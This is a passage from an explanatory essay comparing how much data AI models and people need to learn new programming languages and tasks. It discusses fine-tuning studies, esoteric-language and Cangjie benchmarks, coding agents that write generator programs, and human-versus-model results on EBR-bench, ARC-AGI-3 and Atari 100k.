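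Models with far more pretraining, including a lot of code, score much higher after similar fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Olmedo's 400,000 trajectories raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 4.0% to 26.8%, and a 1.7-billion-weight model reached 18.6%. An 8-billion-weight model reached 39.0% with the 66,000 trajectories in *SWE-smith-mini_swe_agent_plus-trajectories-66k* (2025), and another reached 42.2% with 18,000 in *SWE-Lego*. These projects used different agents and better-filtered records, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining, but pretraining probably explains some of the tenfold difference. The web twin may have been a poor programmer simply because its training run was small by current standards, with 13 billion weights and a few hundred billion tokens' worth of computation.

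We also can't be certain that talkie's training text contained nothing about computers. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, so some later documents got past the date filter. If one token in ten thousand came from modern programming texts, that would be 26 million tokens, about as many as Giagnorio and colleagues used to teach Gleam. Talkie writes only very basic Python, so a leak that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Talkie also had a disadvantage the twin didn't, because its text came from scanned pages full of misread letters. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on raw scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

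The experiment supports the claim that a model previously trained on little or no code can learn to repair a few real programs from about a billion tokens of examples.

### Many attempts at each problem

Imitating recorded solutions is one way to train on coding tasks. Another is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training mentioned earlier. In a common version called GRPO, a solution might score 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training compares it with a group of the model's solutions to the same problem, using

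advantage = (solution's score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

and makes the tokens in a solution more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 4 of 16 solutions pass, each of the four has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why developers usually have a model imitate good solutions first.

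Patel gives no source for the figure of hundreds to thousands of attempts per problem, and published recipes often use fewer. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question when it trained its R1 reasoning model, released in 2025, so a model trained that way would have to return to the same problem a dozen times or more to reach the hundreds. Together AI's *coderforge preview* describes recording attempts for a model to imitate, with four attempts at each SWE-smith problem and eight at each problem from two other sets, and keeping only the attempts that passed all the tests. The largest laboratories may well use far more attempts, particularly on hard problems.

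Models often train on tens of thousands of tasks. SWE-Lego has 32,000 and SWE-smith 50,000, while the students in the semester-long Lisp course solved 125. At four to sixteen attempts per task, a model would make 128,000 to 512,000 attempts on 32,000 tasks, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many as a student who tries each Lisp problem once. The Lisp exercises were much easier, though, and came with a tutor that explained mistakes. A failed test shows only that something is wrong in a solution that may be thousands of tokens long.

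### The ratios

The earlier estimate for people learning a first programming language was 54,000 to 920,000 tokens of code and explanation. For a programmer learning a second language, the estimate was one to three and a half hours of coding to learn the basic rules. Someone reading without a break for that long would cover about 19,000 to 67,000 tokens. Some programmers might also read all of Gleam's official documentation, which is about 100,000 tokens, so the range is roughly 20,000 to 170,000 tokens.

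| What the model learned from | Tokens | Multiple of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **First language** | | |
| LoopCoder-v2, all code | 9 trillion | 10 million to 170 million |
| phi-1, all text | 7 billion | 7,600 to 130,000 |
| talkie, fine-tuning | about 1.06 billion | 1,200 to 20,000 |
| **Added language** | | |
| Gleam, all files and manuals | 28.3 million | 170 to 1,400 |
| MoonBit, all files and manuals | 13.7 million | 80 to 690 |
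| MoonBit, described functions | 0.5 million | 3 to 25 |

The table counts distinct tokens where the source gives them. Counting every pass would multiply the Gleam and MoonBit figures by five.

The first row is the least informative, since LoopCoder-v2 learned 103 languages to a much higher standard than a first course aims for. Talkie is a better comparison for a beginner, because both could read English before they started. But it trained on harder tasks than beginners' exercises and mostly failed at them. Phi-1 had to learn both English and Python from 7 billion tokens. That is only 35 times Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a whole childhood, but phi-1 could do little except write short Python functions.

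Patel's remark about the hundred professors holds up fairly well for an added language. The MoonBit code came from 262 repositories, and after training on all of it the model still failed about half of the simple problems. A competent programmer who had spent a day with MoonBit would probably do better, though Giagnorio and colleagues didn't test any programmers. The multiple of 3 to 25 in the last row is for an even lower level of skill, since that model failed nearly two-thirds of the simple problems. Raising it to a programmer's level would take more data, and hardly any more MoonBit code was available.

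## Can a trained model learn an unfamiliar language from its manual?

The leading models of early 2026 could write almost no working programs in a really unfamiliar language when given only its manual. When they could also run programs and keep files, the best of them solved nearly every problem. Their weights didn't change in either case, so any learning happened in context. These models could already program well in other languages. Talkie, which was trained on almost no text about programming, had much less knowledge of programming to draw on and could only make small changes to the Python functions in its input.

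### Five very strange languages

Much of the evidence comes from esoteric languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested five models on the same 80 problems in each of five such languages:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions.
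- Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play, and the compliments and insults in the dialogue stand for numbers.

The problems ranged from printing a greeting to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one problem per language.

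For the esoteric languages, Sharma and Chopra put a manual of 80 to 140 lines, including a few short examples, in the model's input. With only the manual, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any language. Adding three complete solved problems helped little. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their published scores show a smaller one, with the five models together solving 26 of 2,000 problems without the solved examples and 31 with them. GPT-5.4 had the best result, 11.2% in Befunge-98, when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing which tests had failed and what the program had printed. The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter.

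Examples help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four other esoteric languages, including Pyth, a very terse relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% in that study, and they think the models drew on their knowledge of Python.

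### Errors in syntax and errors in meaning

GPT-5.4 failed in two ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of its attempts broke the rules of the language. More often the program ran and gave the wrong answer. The model usually had a sensible method but made a mistake translating it into code, such as moving one memory cell too far or sending the Befunge reader the wrong way at a fork. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of attempts had invalid syntax and never ran. Characters in the Shakespeare programs spoke before coming on stage, and the Whitespace programs contained visible text.

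Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the amount of public code. They think models were trained on enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to write valid programs but not correct ones, and on too little of the other three languages to write even valid programs. Their own counts don't fit this well, since GitHub lists 125 repositories for Whitespace, one of the other three, and only 86 for Befunge-98. The languages also differ in how easy it is to make a syntax error. Brainfuck ignores any character that isn't a command, so an unmatched bracket is almost the only syntax error possible.

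The classification of errors may not be reliable either. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page from March 2026 reports that 59.2% of Shakespeare failures occurred while the program was running, but the revised paper reports that at least 70% occurred before it started.

The 0% in Whitespace is especially hard to interpret because a model might learn every rule of the language and still be bad at producing hundreds of invisible characters in the right order. The follow-up study suggests that this is what happened. Sharma and Chopra checked that models can output the right characters, but found that they kept adding visible text even when told not to.

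### When the models can run programs

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra repeated the test with coding agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026). They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs Unlambda code, was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order in one session and kept its files between problems. It could test programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem to the hidden tests.

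GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over the four languages and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. When Sharma and colleagues ran every session two more times, no score changed by more than two problems. The same six models are much closer together in Python, where they score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

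GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 took part in both studies:

| Language | GPT-5.4, manual only | GPT-5.4, best result in first study | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best result in first study | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

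(The follow-up's list of settings gives Kimi's identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model, so the Kimi comparison may involve two different models.)

Feedback from running programs can't by itself explain GPT-5.4's improvement, because the first study already provided it. The first study even showed the model the tests' inputs and expected outputs, which the follow-up kept hidden. But it allowed only five revisions, while the agents in the follow-up could create their own tests, run them without limit, write helper programs in other languages and reuse code from earlier problems.

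The manuals changed too. The new Brainfuck manual added ready-made snippets for tasks such as copying a cell. The two studies' rules for Shakespeare also conflict, since a sample solution in the first study contains the line "You are 72", which the second study's manual gives as an example of invalid code.

Nobody has tested all these changes one at a time. The March project page describes an earlier trial in which coding agents with access to interpreters scored only 13.8% in Brainfuck, so running programs doesn't guarantee success. Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of test runs allowed per problem, from three to unlimited. Opus improved as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit.

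### From a failed program to a generator

The fourth Brainfuck problem asks for a program that reads two whole numbers and prints their sum. In Python this takes one line. In Brainfuck, each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and input arrives one character at a time as character codes. The code for "7" is 55 and the code for "5" is 53, so a program that adds the codes gets 108 and prints the letter "l". To print 12, a correct program has to convert the codes to the digits they represent, add them, split the result into a 1 and a 2, and turn those back into codes. It must also handle negative numbers and sums too large for one cell, such as 999 + 1.

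Opus first submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 characters, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the Python program is a generator. A simplified piece of one might look like this:

```
def add_into(source, target):
    go_to(source)
    write("[-")
    go_to(target)
    write("+")
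    go_to(source)
    write("]")
```

The function `go_to` tracks the current cell and writes the arrows needed to reach another. Starting from cell 0, `add_into(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`. This code moves right to cell 1, then repeats a loop that subtracts one from cell 1 and adds one to cell 0 until cell 1 reaches zero. If the two numbers are in cells 1 and 9, the loop needs eight arrows in each direction, and the Python code always produces the correct number.

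Opus wrote functions like this for copying, comparing and subtracting. It stored each decimal digit in its own cell and the minus sign in another. The generator produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six hidden tests.

In another recorded session, Opus started on the same problem with a generator. Its first attempt passed only two tests because large sums overflowed and it mishandled negative numbers. Opus fixed the generator instead of editing the Brainfuck directly. Many problems later, it computed lowest common multiples by combining its existing code for multiplication and greatest common divisors. In this session it could return to problems it had skipped, and it solved several of the hardest ones on its second try, after it had written more functions.

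### Taking generators away and giving them to weaker agents

Sharma and colleagues then made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus went from solving 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29. The choice of Python for the generators mattered little. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, while Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

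The ban probably exaggerates the effect of generators, because Sharma and colleagues enforced it by removing the agents' command line, which has many other uses. Even without the command line, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by hand, up from five in its best Brainfuck result in the first study. Some of the improvement therefore came from something other than generators, such as unlimited testing.

Three weaker agents received help based on what the stronger ones had done. Some of it was written advice to generate the code from Python, keep one digit per cell, test negative numbers and zero, and fix the generator when something goes wrong. In a further test, the agents also received a small library. For Brainfuck, it contained notes and general-purpose Python functions for building generators, and for Befunge-98, it was a simulator for checking programs. Neither library contained a solution to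 any of the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Brainfuck, advice | Brainfuck, advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Befunge-98, advice | Befunge-98, advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

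Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could follow the idea but couldn't build the tools to carry it out. This seems right for Brainfuck, where Sonnet gained nothing from detailed advice. But the library handled some of the hardest parts of the task, so Sonnet's score of 64 with it isn't evidence that Sonnet had learned as much about Brainfuck as Opus had. Haiku failed even with the library, so using it must have taken some skill.

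### A new language for ordinary work

Esoteric languages are awkward on purpose, and even someone who knew Brainfuck well would find it slow to write. Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, is closer to what a working programmer might have to learn. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Cangjie when there was still little public code in it. The paper adapted 155 of the 164 HumanEval problems from Python to Cangjie.

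The models worked as agents with access to the official documentation. They could search it in their own words, browse its table of contents, look up a data type, run pieces of code and submit a full solution to some public tests. They had up to 15 steps for each problem, and a separate set of private tests determined the score.

On one problem, Qwen3-Max first searched for how to split text and how to turn text into a number. It tried to open a page that didn't exist, then found the right one through the table of contents. It tested the conversion separately before writing the whole function. The first full version mishandled a value that might be missing, and a later one lacked an import statement. The model looked up the correct import and submitted a working solution on the twelfth step.

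Qwen3-Max solved 7.74% of the problems with no documentation and no way to run code, and 73.55% as a full agent. Shen and colleagues also removed one kind of help at a time. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the share of valid programs that also gave the right answers. A program is valid if it compiles, meaning Cangjie's own software accepts it.

| Set-up | Correct | Compiled | Correct, of those that compiled |
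|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, no help | 7.74% | 9.03% | 86% |
| One round of searching the documentation | 46.45% | 50.97% | 91% |
| Up to five rounds of searching | 52.90% | 57.42% | 92% |
| Full agent | 73.55% | 80.65% | 91% |
| Agent without running or submitting code | 53.55% | 59.35% | 90% |
| Agent without search | 53.55% | 60.00% | 89% |
| Agent without type lookup | 57.42% | 61.29% | 94% |
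| Agent without browsing | 65.81% | 70.97% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 34.84% | 47.10% | 74% |

Reading the documentation accounts for about 45 points of the gain, and running code for another 20. Nearly all of the improvement came from getting programs to compile. In almost every set-up, about nine in ten of the programs that compiled were correct, so the model's trouble was mostly with Cangjie's syntax, types and libraries. HumanEval is old and famous, so Qwen3-Max very likely already knew how to solve these problems in Python.

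Shen and colleagues never removed all of the documentation while letting the agent run code, so we don't know how far it would have got by trial and error. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026), an agent had to work out the grammars of three query languages for searching computer logs. The results of running queries were crucial, but the agent could do without the documentation. However, finding out which queries are valid is a narrower task than writing programs. An agent can find out where a bracket goes by experiment, but guessing the name of a library function could take a huge number of tries.

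### The manual compared with training

The fine-tuned model scored 34.84%, much lower than the model given the manual, but the two models are very different. DeepSeek-Coder has 6.7 billion weights, while Qwen3-Max is far larger and newer. About a quarter of the fine-tuned model's valid programs gave wrong answers, compared with a tenth of Qwen3-Max's, so some of the difference in scores probably has nothing to do with Cangjie. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned on Cangjie code and the other given only the manual.

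When translating Java to Cangjie, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights produced valid programs 85.45% of the time, slightly more often than any of the three agents. But the agents' translations were correct more often, 64% to 76% of the time compared with 61% for the fine-tuned model.

Newer models have had similar trouble with FORM, a language for the long algebraic calculations of particle physics. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), the models tested without documentation, including GLM-5.2 with its 756 billion weights, wrote no valid programs on a set of 100 tasks. They did better on 32 self-contained problems that required less knowledge of FORM's peculiarities, and GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of those.

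The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights and tested it without the documentation against much larger models that had it. The small model did clearly better on one of the four sets of tasks and on part of another. The samples in the other two sets were too small to show which did better. A fine-tuned model can therefore outperform a much larger one that has the documentation.

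### Does writing Python count as learning Brainfuck?

An agent that generates Brainfuck from Python has arguably avoided learning Brainfuck, because it does most of its reasoning in Python, which it learned in pretraining. The fairer figure is the best score for writing Brainfuck directly, which is 29 out of 80.

But a generator works only if its author understands the target language. To write `add_into`, Opus had to know what the loop does and where the pointer ends up, and any misunderstanding would have produced thousands of wrong characters. Programmers do much the same when they write in C and let a compiler produce the machine code, although someone else wrote the compiler.

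GPT-5.4's result in Shakespeare answers the objection better. Sharma and colleagues found that the strong agents could write Shakespeare programs without relying mainly on generators, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems. By contrast, Opus wrote an 84-line Python tool before attempting its first Whitespace problem and used it for the rest of the session. Opus scored 100% in Whitespace, where every model had scored 0% when typing the characters directly.

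We can't tell from these studies whether a person would do better. Sharma and Chopra say they have no human baseline, and the follow-up compares AI agents only with one another. The closest evidence comes from one of the researchers, who used the manuals and interpreters to write correct solutions to most of the problems in all five languages. Sharma and Chopra take this as proof that the manuals contain enough information, but they don't say how long it took or how many attempts failed. The researcher could also test programs freely, which the agents could do only in the second study.

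### How unfamiliar the languages are

None of these languages is completely new to the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.16% of the Cangjie problems with no documentation, so it must have learned some Cangjie in training. GitHub lists about 2,000 Brainfuck repositories, and explanations of it are easy to find online.

Estimates of how rare these languages are depend heavily on what is counted. Brainfuck is about 340 times rarer than Python by number of repositories, but about 100,000 times rarer by number of files in a large public collection of code. By the same file count, Befunge-98 and Whitespace are about a million times rarer than Python, and Shakespeare is about ten million times rarer. If the file ratios also held for tokens, a model trained on 630 billion tokens of Python (the average for the ten biggest languages in LoopCoder-v2's training data) would have seen about 6 million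 tokens of Brainfuck, 600,000 each of Befunge-98 and Whitespace, and 60,000 of Shakespeare. Amounts like these could matter, since half a million tokens of MoonBit were enough to triple one model's HumanEval score.

However, the agents' scores don't rise with the amount of public code. Sonnet solved every Whitespace problem but only 15% of those in Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages. GPT-5.4 scored 100% in Shakespeare, the rarest. Earlier exposure may have made the manuals easier to follow, but it can't explain GPT-5.4's rise from about 2% to nearly 100%, because both scores come from the same model.

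A language that researchers invented after a model's training would settle the question, and both esoteric-language papers recommend trying one. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes something close to this for artificial languages that have nothing to do with programming. The researchers trained a model on sequences of tokens and used a new, randomly generated language for each sequence. The model never sees the rules, so it can predict the next token only by working out the language from the tokens so far. An ideal learner would use

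P(next token) = Σ P(next token | language) × P(language | tokens so far)

where both chances of the next token also depend on the tokens so far, and the sum covers every language the generator could have produced. Each new token shifts the odds towards the languages that predicted it, just as each semicolon shifted the odds between the two rules in the earlier example. The model approximates this calculation with fixed weights. It can therefore pick up a language that it has never seen, although every language comes from the same family as those it trained on.

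### What remains after the session

Sharma and Chopra took the failure of worked examples as a sign that in-context learning isn't real learning. In a workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench*, they argue that it "primarily activates training priors", meaning that examples only bring out what a model already knows. But in their own follow-up, Opus returned to problems it had failed and solved them with functions it had since written and tested. We would probably call that learning in a student, which makes their claim harder to believe.

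A student would also remember some of what they learned the next day, whereas an agent without its files would have to start again from the manual. Notes can matter even within a session. In repeated games run by the research group Epoch AI, notes are an agent's only way to keep specific details after the software shortens its history.

Saved files can be used in later sessions, and even by a different model. The Brainfuck library came mostly from Opus's work, and with it Sonnet solved 64 problems instead of 12. However, people chose what went into the library. Sharma and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether agents can save useful notes for themselves and build on them over many sessions.

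A model that is allowed to keep its manual has very little to read. At 12 tokens a line, the longest manual in the first study is about 1,700 tokens. That is far less than the 20,000 to 170,000 tokens estimated earlier for a programmer learning a second programming language, although it leaves out the error messages and program output that an agent collects for itself.

Rereading also increases the amount of text a model takes in. The Cangjie agents started afresh on every problem and could take in up to 128,000 tokens each time. Over 155 problems, that allows almost 20 million tokens, more than the 13.7 million that Giagnorio and colleagues used to train a model on MoonBit. The agents probably used much less than the limit, and most of what they read would have been the same few pages repeatedly.

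## How do people and models compare on the same new task?

By late 2026, the best language models were improving with practice at an unfamiliar board game almost as much as people did. One model also finished a set of new puzzle games in about half as many moves as a typical successful player. These models learned in context, while programs that learn by changing their weights have beaten human scores in many Atari video games after two hours of play but score almost nothing in others. None of these tests involves a new programming language, but unlike the experiments on esoteric languages, they give people and machines the same task.

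### Ten tries at a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test based on Earthborne Rangers, a game in which a player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models probably didn't memorise it in training. Each player gets ten playthroughs of the opening segment, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, so the first eight are practice. One sample is a whole playthrough of dozens of rounds.

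At first, the models' scores stayed roughly flat with practice. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 consecutive games each. All three scored far below one experienced player, who completed 20 objectives. Epoch AI guessed that new players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first try, so the models may have started ahead of most beginners.

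Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. Enemies and obstacles remove cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck is empty. Random play cost 3.5 cards of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and an expert could keep the loss to about 0.6. Those averages allowed 5.3, 7.7 and 15 rounds per day, which fits

rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

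if the player starts with 24 cards and also draws one each round. The models had the rulebook, but 30 playthroughs didn't teach them to avoid fatigue.

The models Epoch AI examined also explored very little. Players choose among 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, yet the models spent at least half of their practice playthroughs on a single type. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

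In July and August 2026, Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions, for up to 60 hours each. Some already knew the game, and two dropped out early. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI measured improvement differently for people and models:

person's gain = best of the two scored playthroughs − best of the first two

model's gain = best of the two scored playthroughs − best of two in a separate run with no practice

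In the separate run, the model has to score well immediately. The people knew that their first playthroughs didn't count, so they may have held back at the start, which would make their gains look larger. Epoch AI read the records of their games and found nobody who treated the early ones as throwaways.

Within a few months, models went from learning nothing to learning nearly as much as people. In July, their gains were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Whether they were first depends on whether the Opus result counts.

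According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used it too. Epoch AI has since banned the card, so recent models play a slightly harder game than the people did.

The test also depends heavily on note-taking. Generality Labs, which audited it for Epoch AI, found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill. A model might therefore work out a good strategy and then lose it, so the July results may understate how much the models learned within each playthrough.

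A study by Yingying Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI agents. According to a Japanese summary of the study, *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games, or about 22 matches each. The researchers examined how players chose their moves as well as whether they won. After about ten matches, the students had mostly switched from taking the largest immediate gain to planning ahead. On measures specific to each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved. Four AI agents designed to learn from their own experience improved only briefly and unevenly. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their matches but couldn't turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

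### Counting moves in unfamiliar puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3, the third set of tests based on Chollet's ideas, contains 135 puzzle games with several levels each. Players know which actions are available but get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. Here, a sample is one action. ARC Prize counts actions because players get information from the game by acting, and an efficient learner should need little information to find a strategy that works.

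The human figures come from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game they played. At least two people solved each game, which is all ARC Prize means when it describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. Across the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, while only two of 14 solved one of the hardest.

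ARC Prize originally compared every player with the second-best person on each level. That made the score too sensitive to luck, because a player could make an unlucky choice early on and have no way to match the record. The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. At the launch in March 2026, the score for a level was

(baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

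up to a maximum of 100%, so a player who took twice as many actions as the baseline scored 25%. ARC Prize has since raised the maximum to 115%, which lets a player make up for one poor level by doing well on others. The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so a player who matches it throughout a game has done better than the typical person who tried.

Chollet (2026) reported that leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9%, according to ARC Prize. In a closely related run, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than models even after models could solve the games.

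Astra's score depended on what it could remember. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored at most 62.7%. The 99.9% came from software that also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. With the same weights and the lowest reasoning setting above "none", Astra scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with the fuller memory. People keep their own reasoning in mind, so the fuller memory seems the fairer comparison, although it records far more than a person could hold in mind.

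Action counts don't include the thinking done between actions. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in computing, while ARC Prize's human players cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Astra's developers could also have trained it on the public games or similar ones, while ARC Prize's players had no such preparation. The games are also fairly simple, with fixed rules and goals. Still, the result is a direct counterexample to the idea that a model always needs more experience of a new task than a person does.

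ARC Prize also noticed that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. If so, comparing the number of actions on completed levels may reveal little about how gradually a model learns. The number of actions a model needs before it grasps the rules would be more informative.

### Puzzles that suit people who can see

The first ARC puzzles were static. Each shows two to four samples, and the player has to work out the rule behind them and apply it to a new grid. A sample is a pair of coloured grids in which the second follows from the first by that rule. The rule might be that coloured squares fall to the bottom, which people can often see at a glance. But a language model usually receives the grid as a string of tokens, in which a square and the one below it can be 30 positions apart.

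Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that researchers had wrongly treated ARC puzzles as language problems. Many of the rules involve reflection, symmetry or gravity, which people have seen all their lives. Hu and colleagues built a small image-processing network with 18 million weights and trained it only on these puzzles. Its design favours relationships between nearby squares, and they repeatedly moved and enlarged the grids during training so that the network would recognise the same pattern at any position or size.

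For each new puzzle, the network trained a little more on the two to four examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. This took about 70 seconds on one graphics processor. The network solved 54.5% of the puzzles with two guesses at each, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the reported average for people.

So a network can learn a new rule from a handful of examples by changing its weights, as long as it starts with the right preferences. But Hu and colleagues first trained their network on about 400,000 pairs of grids from 400 other puzzles. That is much more practice than any human player gets, though tiny compared with a language model's pretraining.

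The result supports the claim that visual knowledge helps with ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much of people's advantage came from vision. Measuring that would require giving people the same puzzles as strings of digits. Some of the advantage is deliberate, because Chollet meant the puzzles to draw on basic geometry. The best models now do well despite it. The Decoder, an AI news site, described the first two versions of the test as effectively saturated by the time the third came out.

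### Two hours of Atari

In the Atari 100k test, a program starts with random weights and learns one video game at a time. A sample is one decision about which button to press. The program gets 100,000 decisions, each lasting four frames. At 60 frames a second, the 400,000 frames take about one hour and 51 minutes. Researchers then convert the game score to a common scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

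Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human average scores 1.

In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 over the 26 games in the test. Their scores for individual games give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so they may have averaged the runs differently. The table shows seven of the games, with the last column calculated from the printed scores.

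| Game | Random play | EfficientZero V2 | Human | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 400.1 | 30.5 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152.1 | 22,773.5 | 1,971.0 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 1.18 |
| Ms Pacman | 307.3 | 2,251.0 | 6,951.6 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 1,974.0 | 42,054.7 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 99.8 | 69,571.3 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0 |

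The mean makes the program look better than it was on most games. Five games account for about two-thirds of the total, and people scored higher on 11 of the 26. The original EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), had a reported mean of 1.90 and beat people on 14 games. Three years of work raised the mean considerably, but the newer program beat people on only one more game.

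Rare rewards explain some of the failures. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. A program that begins by pressing random buttons may never score a point, and then it has no success to learn from. A person understands the aim almost immediately. But programs can sometimes learn even when rewards are rare. Another program in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 25.5 in Freeway, close to the human 29.6. EfficientZero V2 itself got nearly twice the score of DreamerV3, an earlier program, on a simulated task in which a cart swings up a pole and gets few rewards.

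Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged only the middle half of the results so that a few huge scores wouldn't distort the average. Their program, which combines five networks, scored 0.96, just under the human level. They point out that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. People would probably lead by more in games that did.

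Reaching human level on every game took far more play. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the program Agent57 was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger set, and it needed nearly 80 billion frames. That is about 42 years of continuous play. The paper describes a way to cut the experience needed to pass the human level by a factor of 200, which would still be about 11 weeks of play.

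The two-hour results are good evidence against the idea that learning by adjusting weights always takes thousands of times more experience than a person needs. Programs that started with random weights beat the human score in about half of the games. The programs had the advantage of replaying each sample many times, and EfficientZero V2 also practised on moves it simulated. The human players had the advantage of already recognising things like roads and ladders.

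### Reading scrambled code

One recent experiment compares how well people and models understand code, but not how they learn it. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave models a task that 50 computer science undergraduates had already done. Each student or model read a short Python or JavaScript function and predicted its output for a given input. The researchers used 20 functions and scrambled each in several ways that left its behaviour unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the students and the two best models.

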